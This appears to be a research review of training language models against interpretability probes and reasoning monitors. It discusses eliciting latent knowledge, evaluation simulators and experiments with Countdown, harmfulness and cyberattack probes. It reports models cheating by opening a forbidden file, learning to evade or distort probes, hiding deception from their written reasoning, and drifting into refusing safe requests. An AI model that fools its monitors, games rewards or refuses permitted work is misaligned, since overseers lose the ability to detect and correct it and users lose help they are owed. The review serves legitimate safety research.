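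A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* called held-back tests a core part of machine learning, and argued that developers who gave up on them altogether should at least admit that they were in an emergency. The author replied that the test set is only an analogy, and that parents, by contrast, rarely avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to test the child there later. The author admitted that this comparison isn't a clean argument either, and that perhaps parents should do more of this. Still, it points to a real drawback of holding situations back for testing, since a model may be less likely to think well in high-stakes situations if nobody has trained it on anything similar.

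Keeping a test out of training doesn't guarantee that it works, either. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warns that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of its written reasoning.

### How independent the held-back tools are

Critics and defenders come closest to agreeing on a rule from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In a comment on the same essay, he writes that he sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on written reasoning. But he insists that developers keep some test they never train on, and that they never train on "anything remotely similar to it either". *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* calls this the actual red line.

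The same review distinguishes two ways detectors can be similar. They can have the same blind spots, or they can get worse together when training targets one of them.

Two probes can share blind spots that their individual accuracy doesn't reveal. Suppose each probe misses 10 of the same 100 lies. In the simplest case, training against the first probe leaves only the 10 lies it misses. If the second probe's misses are unrelated to the first's, it will catch about 9 of those 10. If the two probes share 8 of their misses, it will catch only 2. In both cases the second probe catches 90 per cent of the original 100 lies, so a developer can't use that figure alone to judge how useful the probe will be after training. The developer also has to measure how often both probes miss the same lie.

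Detectors can also fail together if they rely on the same representation. Two linear probes at the same layer, even if trained on different examples, can both depend on the network encoding dishonesty in a way that a weighted sum can detect. Training that changes this encoding can defeat both. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one commenter guessed that ordinary reinforcement learning might be worse than backpropagating through a probe, because a direct gradient would probably exploit the quirks of that one probe, while reinforcement learning might find a way of thinking that evades many probes. Nanda replied that he would rather do the research than guess.

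Held-back tools also lose value as tests as developers respond to what the tools reveal. One commenter on williawa's essay, who credits the idea to Herbie Bradley, suggests training against a tool once it has almost no value left as a test. Another points out that this justifies doing so only at the end of training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes more strictly that a company that trains on interpretability should run its evaluations on the version from before that training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both equally available. This prevents the training from compromising the test, but the company would then be testing a different model from the one most people would probably use.

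### Choosing changes that training won't resist

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination probes, answered the objection in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He proposes "intentional design", which means using interpretability to see what each training example would teach a model and then choosing which lessons it learns. In his example, a model trained on many texts of basic mathematics written in the voice of a pirate gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can split the training update into labelled features, some for mathematics and some for pirate speech, and a developer might want to keep only the mathematics features.

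The obvious method is to remove the pirate part. If g is the update and v is the pirate direction, scaled to length 1, the developer applies

g′ = g − (g·v)v.

The new update has no component along v. McGrath says this fails because training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, so the model finds another way to represent it. He concludes that, as a general principle, one should avoid fighting gradient descent. He lists gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data, among the methods that inspired Goodfire's work.

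Nanda explains the principle by noting that training usually takes the path of least resistance. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating an intervention, the intervention has to withstand every way of defeating it that training can find. But if the model can also do well in an acceptable way, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than learning that way. The Countdown puzzle is a task of the second kind, since honest attempts can earn full reward.

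McGrath agrees that naively backpropagating through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. He cites the frozen-copy reward of Prasad and colleagues as a modification that avoids this problem. Goodfire presents that reward as its first demonstration of intentional design.

To keep an independent check, McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools run constantly and so have to use little compute, which would make sparse autoencoders suitable. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use slower tools for testing, such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath also expects AI agents that do interpretability research to become very good at testing.

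He acknowledges a limit to this separation. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and a model might represent something in a way that none of them can capture. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they are more flexible. A flexible tool may well detect a concept whose representation has changed so that a linear probe can no longer find it, but someone still has to check the tool's answers, and there may be no known cases of successful deception to check them against.

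McGrath calls all these solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with him and his colleague Dan Balsam, describes the techniques as immature and probably unsuitable for today's frontier models.

### Research before deployment

The essay started an argument on the forum LessWrong, where Satya Benson asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* whether the company was managing the risks properly. One reply noted that choosing among the parts of an update is different from penalising bad thoughts. Another answered that the difference would matter only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the training pressure would shift to the parts they didn't understand. This standard seems too strict if Nanda is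 right about easy paths, because a hidden path matters only when it is easier to learn than the acceptable one. But developers who can't interpret most of an update will have trouble knowing whether such a path exists. McGrath himself says that perhaps the hardest open problem is that the meanings of a model's components drift during training.

Nanda defends the research without claiming that companies should use its results. He argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a measure but forbid internal states. He calls the special suspicion of interpretability an "isolated demand for rigor". John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he thinks training on human feedback is also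 a terrible idea, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. The essay also cites Bronson Schoen, who distinguishes training on behaviour from training on written reasoning or internal states, because the latter two are "causally upstream" of behaviour. If training makes a model's behaviour misleading, developers can still examine what produced it, but there may be nothing further upstream to examine if its internal states become misleading too.

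Nanda guesses that people who oppose even the research expect it to produce harmful methods that companies will then adopt. He thinks adoption is unlikely soon because changing a frontier company's training system would be very painful. When a commenter asked why a company couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward, Nanda granted that this version would be only "fairly annoying", and a later comment gave an estimate of a few days at most for the change. Inconvenience is therefore a weak safeguard against adoption. The better argument for the research is that nobody yet knows which methods damage which tools, and researchers can find out by experimenting on small models without putting a frontier model at risk. Another commenter objected mainly to the possibility that Goodfire would sell such methods to frontier companies. Nanda said that would surprise him.

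Nanda also doubts that interpretability is ready to serve as a test set, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts. If he is right, developers who keep such tools out of training may give up a benefit to protect a check that doesn't work yet, since a tool can be too unreliable for testing and still be useful in training, as PROPEL's barely accurate probes were. But training on the tool might spoil a representation that a better tool could have read later.

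He worries less about mundane uses, such as teaching a model to write cleaner code, than about attempts to train away deception. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sees a danger in mundane uses too, at least for written reasoning, because many small product fixes could together remove the evidence of real scheming.

### Byrnes's doubts about relying on interpretability

Although Byrnes wants reward to depend on an AI's thoughts, he calls Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument "100% right". In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he writes that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, unless interpretability becomes complete enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers a long shot. He is more hopeful about a brain-like design in which reward doesn't directly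 train the beliefs that the decoder reads. He later added that even this design isn't fully protected, because a deceptive plan that the decoder happened to miss would earn reward, and the AI would repeat it.

Byrnes doesn't think people should count on interpretability to make such an AI safe, even if they never train on it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points out that some of what an AI learns may be hard to describe, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. If it takes careful work to understand one concept, it is unclear how anyone would understand millions. The AI would also keep learning as it ran, so its developers might have to keep pausing it to analyse it again. A more careless company that let its AI run without pauses would overtake them.

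The first two problems are less serious for a developer who only wants to detect lying, since that requires finding one concept, not everything the AI knows. Continual learning is a bigger problem for the plan to hold tools back from training. Before release, developers can test a model that has stopped changing, but an AI that learns on the job would need new tests for as long as it was in use. Each time developers corrected the AI in response to those tests, the tools would become less independent of its training.

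## Whether the decoder reads the concept that was meant

A decoder meant to catch lying has to detect what the model represents as true. High accuracy on labelled examples doesn't prove that it does, because each label records what somebody believed about the example. A decoder trained on such labels may instead detect what a labeller would believe.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the predicted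 video still looks perfect.

The predictor must represent the swap somewhere inside it, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. So the developers add a decoder, called the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in scenes where people can't be sure.

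Two different reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" reports, in human terms, what the predictor represents about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they fit the labels equally well.

In ARC's version, the reporter can be a large network that simulates a person by itself. A linear probe can't do that, but a language model trained on human writing probably already represents what people tend to believe, and a probe could read that instead of the truth. Suppose T is +1 if a network represents the diamond as present and −1 if it represents it as missing, and H is +1 if a person watching would think the diamond was there and −1 if not. A probe estimates the probability that the diamond is present as p = sigmoid(aT + bH).

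| Weights | Diamond safe | Obvious theft | Theft nobody can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0 (direct translator) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a = 0, b = 4 (human simulator) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| a = 2, b = 2 (an even mixture) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The labelled scenes cover only the "safe" and "obvious theft" columns, where all three probes agree, so no number of additional labels of the same kind would distinguish them. The usual penalty on large weights would pick the even mixture, which gives no clear answer in the one case that matters. If the labellers miss a theft and mark the diamond as safe, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator.

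### Better labels and their limits

Labelling some scenes that would fool an observer is a partial remedy. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera, and then record what really happened. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the label wrong, but one that simulates a very thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right. That second reporter still fails if the AI tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

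AI assistants could help people label a wider range of scenes by teaching them more physics. ARC objects that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor could therefore stay ahead of anything people learn with the same compute. Its best model of the world might also represent only atoms, with nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Someone would then have to connect its concepts of atoms to the human concept of a diamond, which is related to the brain's symbol grounding problem.

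Another approach is to keep the labels and add a penalty that falls more heavily on a human simulator than on a direct translator. A penalty on complexity does this only if the translator's mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones is simpler than the simulator's model of human reasoning. The mapping grows with the predictor, so for a large enough predictor it could be the more complex of the two. ARC considered a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This penalty works only if the training questions are hard enough that simulating a person takes longer than translating.

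ARC later offered prizes for new ideas. Some entries proposed detecting a human simulator by how easily it adapts to predicting other human behaviour, such as people's estimates of their own uncertainty. ARC's *ELK prize results* answers that a simulator could be scrambled so that it is useless for anything else. The scrambled version might still be simpler and faster than the direct translator.

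ARC rejects a method as soon as it finds one conceivable case of failure. These counterexamples therefore show that labels can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often a probe on a real model would be a human simulator.

### What later work has answered

The most encouraging evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to make errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic mistakes when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

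These probes mostly tracked the models' internal knowledge rather than their written output, as a reward decoder must. But the experimenters knew every answer, and the errors were simple ones added by fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how a probe would behave when a model has knowledge that no labeller could discover.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a negative result for that harder case. It uses the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives whatever answer its grader would mark as correct. It proves that if the grader's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, then any agent that earns the most reward possible in every situation is an evaluation simulator. It also proves that even with perfect grading during training, a method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still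 produce an evaluation simulator if the grader would make mistakes elsewhere. In the paper's example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict the engineer's judgment instead, and the difference appears only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem about perfect grading shows that the simulator is possible, not that it is likely. In practice, training favours some solutions over others. A small probe, for instance, tends to learn whatever the network represents most clearly. The theorem also covers only feedback on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability as future work. But a probe trained on human labels only partly avoids the problem, because the labels include the labellers' mistakes. Similarly, the hallucination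 probes could be simulators of Gemini, because they were trained on its labels.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) aims to overcome the limits of any single grader. It trains a model with graders of varying quality, tells the model how good the current grader is, and after training prompts it for answers that an ideal grader would approve. This depends on the model extrapolating correctly beyond every grader used in training, which is again the problem of generalizing from easy questions to hard ones.

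### Detecting a concept and finding what the model uses

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so even a probe that detects the truth may be decoding information that doesn't affect the model's output. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself instead of decoding it from the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word a random label and measuring how well the same probe learns those labels. If it learns them almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

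A more direct test is to delete the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how important that property was for the model's task.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to a probe for truth. The researchers gave Google's Gemma-2-9B simple factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top 100 features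 in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then removed equal-sized groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. The last column comes from a stricter version, in which they ranked the features on half the statements and counted flips on the other half.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13 to 27% | 12.2% |
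| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

The researchers chose the features high in both rankings partly for their influence on the output, so those features were bound to have some effect. The small effect of the features the probe weights most heavily is more informative. Removing them changed the probe's own score far more than it changed the answers. But the difference is modest in the stricter version, and part of it comes from judging features by their weights alone, since a heavily weighted feature contributes nothing while it is inactive. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, the selected features flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for those with the largest weights.

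Removing 16 of the features that were high in both rankings changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model leaned towards "False" whether or not that was correct, so finding features that it uses did not make it more honest.

In the opposite mismatch, a direction controls behaviour but is hard to recognise in ordinary text. Fel and colleagues wanted to stop OLMo 3, an open language model, from becoming sycophantic, which they measured by how often it changed an answer after a user challenged it. Before any training, they added candidate directions to the model's activations to see which had the most influence. With the best one, they could set the rate anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent, whereas a random direction only lowered it to 43 per cent. Yet in the training data, the words that most activated this direction looked no more sycophantic than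 those that activated a random one. Most related to formatting or the start and end of a passage.

Even so, the direction was a good training target. When the researchers trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers, they penalised it for relying on the direction. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept the benchmark gains that preference training normally brings. Filtering the data with the same direction had achieved little. In this case, the test of influence predicted what would work in training better than inspecting the examples did.

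### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction, a difference of means and a trained probe, on the task of telling land birds from water birds in pictures. In the 2,066 training pictures, every land bird appeared in front of land and every water bird in front of water, so a classifier could get a perfect score using only the background. The test set showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

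To discourage the shortcut, they used 64 other birds, each pictured on both backgrounds, to find a direction v for the background in a frozen image network. They then trained a classifier on top of that network with an added penalty:

penalty = [(∇s · v)(z · v)]².

Here s is the classifier's output and z is the activations. The factor ∇s · v measures how much the output would change if the activations moved along v, and z · v measures how far along v they already are. The penalty is zero when the output doesn't depend on that direction. Worst-group accuracy was about 90 per cent when v was the difference of means and about 80 per cent when v came from a logistic probe fitted to the same pictures.

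In the invented network used earlier, cheating raises one activation by 2 and another by 1, while the least-squares probe weights them in the proportion 0.5 to 4. A readout with weights (1, −2) is orthogonal to the difference of means, so cheating changes its output by 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. A readout with weights (8, −1) is orthogonal to the probe's direction, since 8 × 0.5 − 1 × 4 = 0, but cheating still changes its output by 8 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 15, which is 83 per cent of the largest change possible for weights of that size. Most of the change happens in the first activation, which a penalty along the probe's direction barely restricts.

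Fel and colleagues also tried directions in between, by maximising

R² × V^γ,

where R² is how well a direction predicts the concept, V is how much the activations vary along it, and γ sets the importance of variation. With γ = 0 this gives the best linear detector, and worst-group accuracy was only 61 to 63 per cent, lower than with the logistic probe. It rose quickly and levelled off for γ between 1, which is the difference of means, and 2. Beyond that it fell, because the direction increasingly followed whatever varied most in the pictures, whether or not that was the background.

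This is strong evidence for the geometry but weaker evidence about rewards. Pictures of the same bird on two backgrounds isolate the concept unusually well, whereas few examples of honest and dishonest text differ in only one respect. The penalty also acts on the classifier's internal dependence on the background, while a detached reward uses only the score. The better detector is therefore still the natural choice for a detached reward. The direction itself matters when a gradient passes directly through the score.

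### Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so someone must then choose which ones to reward. A common method is to pick features that correlate with success. The robot-arm study in *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* did this and found that high-scoring movements didn't help the robot, a result based on only four simulated episodes. The robot's normal policy succeeded in all four, and the researchers' own sampler succeeded in three. Choosing movements by the selected features, by random features, or at random each succeeded in one.

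With four episodes, the difference between three successes and one could easily be luck. The normal policy succeeded every time, so nothing could have improved on it, and the study involved no training. The study shows that a correlation in a small pilot was not enough to make the features useful, and the comparison with random features is a good control.

The forum report of gains on school mathematics, from 64 to 83 per cent, did use real reinforcement learning, but its comparison with a reward for correct answers alone is inconclusive. Its author picked ten "helpful" and ten "harmful" features by comparing correct and incorrect answers to 50 problems. On 100 other problems, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.54 with correctness. A short training run that rewarded only correct answers reached 74 per cent, and one that added the feature reward reached 76. With one run each and a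 test of 100 questions, that difference is well within chance.

The longer run that reached 83 per cent had no matching run without the features. It also used fifteen times as many training questions and a higher learning rate, either of which could explain the improvement. Accuracy on a harder mathematics test stayed near its original level. Another comparison used a single difference of means between right and wrong answers. Its correlation with correctness was 0.51, almost as high as that of the features, but rewarding it gave only 65 per cent. If that gap persists in repeated runs, two signals that predict success about equally well can have very different effects as rewards.

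Neither experiment is strong enough to decide whether such features make good rewards, and the two don't contradict each other. The mathematics run also rewarded correct answers, which limited how far the model could go wrong by optimizing for the features, while the robot had no second reward signal. Features chosen by comparing successes with failures also call for caution because Ma and colleagues, cited by Tiwari and colleagues, found that features selected this way for "reasoning" often respond to particular words instead.

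Looking at what a feature responds to, as well as what it correlates with, seems to help. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays, using images in which every patient with the condition also had a chest drain. They showed an AI agent where each feature was most active and asked it which features marked something other than the disease. The agent picked out drains, electrode leads and text printed on the image. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3 per cent, and training on balanced data gave 56.0 per cent. Several penalties based on the agent's choices matched or beat the balanced result, although the agent never saw a label for drains. The test had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient could change a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

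### Inputs unlike the training data

A decoder may read the right concept in its training examples but fail to read it in other inputs. Google DeepMind encountered this problem when it built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. The table gives the share of attacks that each probe missed and the share of harmless long prompts that it flagged.

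| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores across tokens caused the worst result. Suppose that 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh the request. Taking the highest score instead fixes this but can cause false alarms, since a very long harmless prompt has many chances to contain a passage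 that looks suspicious. The best compromise took the highest score over windows of ten tokens. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

The attack was still detectable in the activations with better arithmetic. Other changes were harder to handle. When another model rewrote the attacks as parts of a story, the window probe missed 42 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt as text. The window probe also missed 26 per cent of conversations that turned malicious over several turns, even though the probes had been trained on similar ones. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe for clear cases and passing about 8 per cent of prompts to a language model.

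These probes monitored users' prompts and were not used in training. A reward decoder faces at least as much change, because reinforcement learning alters the answers it has to score. The prompt format can also matter. In the school mathematics experiment, the author picked the features using plain prompts, and switching to the model's chat format shifted the activations so much that the feature reward stayed negative for 200 steps.

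### How much interpretability a reward needs

For a detached score that ranks answers people can check, labelled examples are enough, as long as developers keep labelling samples of what the policy currently writes. The probe can read something the model doesn't use, provided it scores better answers higher on average, as PROPEL's probes did. Understanding the mechanism would have done little to prevent the failure on long prompts, which a test on such prompts revealed at once.

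When training acts directly on the activations, developers need evidence beyond labels that the concept affects the model's behaviour along the chosen direction, as the bird example shows. They also need this evidence to trust a decoder on questions nobody can answer, because labels can't separate a direct translator from a human simulator there. Intervening on the activations might separate them. If the vault's probe reads whether the diamond is actually there, shifting the activations along the probe's direction should change the predicted result of testing the stone. If it reads what people will believe, the shift should mainly change the prediction of what they will say. This wouldn't be proof, since the two representations may overlap and the test covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

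To guarantee that a decoder reads the intended concept, one would have to explain how the network computes that concept and why the decoder follows it in every situation. Current methods can't provide that explanation for honesty in a large model. Requiring a guarantee would be reasonable for the system Byrnes worries about, which is more capable than its overseers and can find whatever they miss, but excessive for a probe used to check how many World Series titles Babe Ruth won.

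## Whether the decoder survives being optimised against

A decoder that reads the right concept before training can still fail once its score is part of the reward. The policy may learn to give bad answers that the decoder scores highly (semantic evasion), or the policy's activations may change until the decoder no longer reads them correctly (representation evasion). Several studies have found that models can learn to evade a detector.

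Researchers judging an experiment have to check whether the behaviour improved, whether the original probe still works, and whether a refitted probe works. They have to measure the behaviour with something other than the decoder, such as a log of opened files or a separate grader. To test the probes, they usually run a fixed set of labelled texts through the trained model, apply the original probe to the new activations, and then fit a new probe to those activations. Since the texts are the same as before, any loss of accuracy must come from changes inside the network. But these texts usually come from before training, so the test can't show whether the probe would detect a new kind of cheating that the model learned during training.

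Fel and colleagues rank checks by how much of the original monitor each one keeps. From strictest to loosest, the checks are to reuse the original probe, refit a linear probe at the same layer, use a nonlinear probe, probe a different layer, and have a different model read the text. If only the last of these works, the behaviour can still be detected, but nobody can read the concept inside the policy any more.

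### A forbidden file

In the Countdown puzzle, ordinary reinforcement learning soon taught Qwen3.5-9B to open the forbidden file in every attempt, and the model stopped solving puzzles honestly. The same thing happened when Fel and colleagues penalised a random direction in the activations, so subtracting a penalty was not enough by itself to prevent cheating. They also tried deleting, before each update, every attempt that had opened the file, but this worked in only one of three training runs.

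Penalties based on a meaningful direction nearly eliminated the cheating. The researchers compared three versions of the penalty. Two read the current policy's activations, one with the score detached and the other with the gradient let through, and the third used a frozen reader. All three produced similar behaviour, but they had very different effects on the original probe's balanced accuracy on held-out attempts that the untrained model had written.

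| After 150 updates | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.98 | not needed |
| Direct gradient through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| No direct gradient | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

A developer who looked only at behaviour would have had no reason to prefer one version over another. But with the direct gradient, the original probe ended up only slightly better than guessing. A new linear probe could still detect at every checkpoint whether the network was about to make a forbidden call, so the network still represented this information, but in a form the old probe could no longer detect.

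In the versions without a direct gradient, the probe's average accuracy also fell, from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, so its error rate rose from 2 per cent to between 10 and 13 per cent. Training in general probably caused some of this, because the policy's original probe still became less accurate when a separate model supplied the score and no part of the reward depended on the policy's own activations.

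That separate model was the larger Qwen3.6-35B, although the paper also uses the phrase "frozen base", which suggests an earlier copy of the policy. The Countdown results therefore support using a capable separate model as the reader, but they don't test a frozen copy of the policy.

Countdown is also a favourable test for any penalty, because honest attempts can earn full reward. The results are averages over three runs. The trained policies also cheated less on a chess task that was not used in training.

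### Harmful requests

The second experiment did use a frozen copy. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which others had removed the tendency to refuse. There was no task, so the decoded harmfulness score was the whole reward, and a further term kept the policy close to its original behaviour. The score came from a difference of means between harmful and safe answers. The main comparison was with the probe loss from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which passes gradients through a probe on the current policy and refits that probe after every update.

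StrongREJECT, an automated grader, rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. In a harder test, the researchers forced each answer to begin with a few compliant words. They also counted how many safe requests the model answered, since a model that refuses everything would score 0 for harm.

| Model and training | Harm | Harm, forced opening | Safe requests answered | Other safe requests answered | Original probe (AUROC) |
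|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, probe loss | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen-reader reward | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, probe loss | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen-reader reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The frozen-reader reward nearly eliminated harmful answers and left the original probe almost intact, but the trained models refused more safe requests. On safe requests that weren't used to select checkpoints, the refusal rate rose from 9 to 33 per cent for Mistral and from 11 to 19 per cent for Llama. The paper reports refusal rates of 14 to 20 per cent, which understate the problem because they come from safe requests that were used in the selection. The researchers chose which checkpoint to report partly by requiring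 it to answer at least 80 per cent of those requests, so Mistral's 20 per cent was the highest refusal rate the rule allowed.

The probe loss looks worse partly because of the same rule. At higher strengths it also brought Mistral's harm score down to 0.05 or less, but only by making the model refuse too many safe requests or damaging its general ability, so none of those checkpoints qualified. The researchers also tried many more settings for the frozen-reader reward. They varied its strength, the number of samples and how far back to assign blame, but varied only the strength of the probe loss. Tuning can't explain the whole gap, since the frozen-reader reward gave Mistral a harm score below 0.1 at every strength from 0.25 to 4. But each setting had a single training run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

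Training with a text grader did less damage in both respects. When the researchers used StrongREJECT to choose which of Mistral's answers to train on, the original probe's score stayed at 0.86 to 0.87, and the model answered at least 92 per cent of the safe requests used in selection. But harm fell only to 0.25 or 0.27, and with a forced opening it stayed at 0.55 or above.

In longer runs with the frozen reader, the answers got worse while the measurements stayed good. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the harm score was still 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.86 for Llama. But answers to harmful requests now ran to the 256-token limit and were moralising speeches or strings of refusals. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer and condemned illegal activities at length. Mistral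 now answered only 40 per cent of safe requests, and Llama 58 per cent. This is semantic evasion without representation evasion, because the policy had found useless text that scored as harmless. Freezing the reader doesn't prevent this, and neither the harm score nor the probe revealed it.

### What the direct gradient does to a probe

A probe can stop flagging harmful answers without losing any of its ability to tell them apart from safe ones. Suppose harmful answers get a raw score of +2 and safe ones −2, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 3, harmful answers get −1 and safe ones −5. The AUROC is still perfect, because harmful answers still score higher, but the probe flags nothing. Moving the threshold to −3 would make the probe flag only the harmful answers again.

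Libon and colleagues observed a shift of this kind when they trained against a fixed probe. The probe loss fell to zero, so the probe classified every token as safe by a comfortable margin, while the harm score stayed above 0.40. Activations for harmful and safe answers had both shifted across the probe's boundary but remained separable. Measures that use a fixed threshold, such as the balanced accuracy on Countdown, can therefore collapse because of a shift that is easy to correct.

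In the harmfulness experiment, AUROC fell too. With gradients passing through the probe, the original probe's AUROC dropped from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the training probe stayed fixed or was repeatedly refitted. When Fel and colleagues used the same kind of probe only as a detached reward, AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, close to the 0.87 of a model trained without a harm penalty.

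These runs differ in more than the gradient, so the researchers also tested the gradient's effect more directly. They started with a loss that a frozen reader computed from the policy's text, then added a penalty whose gradient passed through the original probe on the policy's own activations. Adding the penalty lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. This is the strongest evidence that the direct gradient itself causes much of the probe's loss of accuracy, although it too comes from single runs.

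Checking a different layer with its own original probe would not have helped much. The probe loss acted on layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers. Long training also made the activations larger. The researchers excluded tokens with unusually large activations from training, so the loss could have been low partly because some tokens' activations had grown too large to be penalised.

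How far a concept's direction rotates during training is a poor guide to whether the original probe still works. On Countdown, the refitted probe pointed about 58 degrees away from the original after training with the direct gradient, but it also pointed 41 to 49 degrees away in the other shaped runs, where the original remained fairly accurate. On Mistral, the difference of means for harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees under the frozen-reader reward, but the original probe kept its AUROC of 0.84.

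The invented network with two activations shows how this can happen. Cheating moved its activations by (2, 1), and the trained probe gave them weights of 0.5 and 4. The probe's score rose by 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5, which gave an AUROC of about 0.94. The next table shows the results of rotating the effect of cheating by 50 degrees in either direction while keeping the noise and the probe the same.

| Effect of cheating on the activations | Change in the probe's score | AUROC of the original probe |
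|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), before training | +5.0 | 0.94 |
| (0.52, 2.17), rotated towards the probe | +9.0 | 0.998 |
| (2.05, −0.89), rotated away from the probe | −2.5 | 0.21 |

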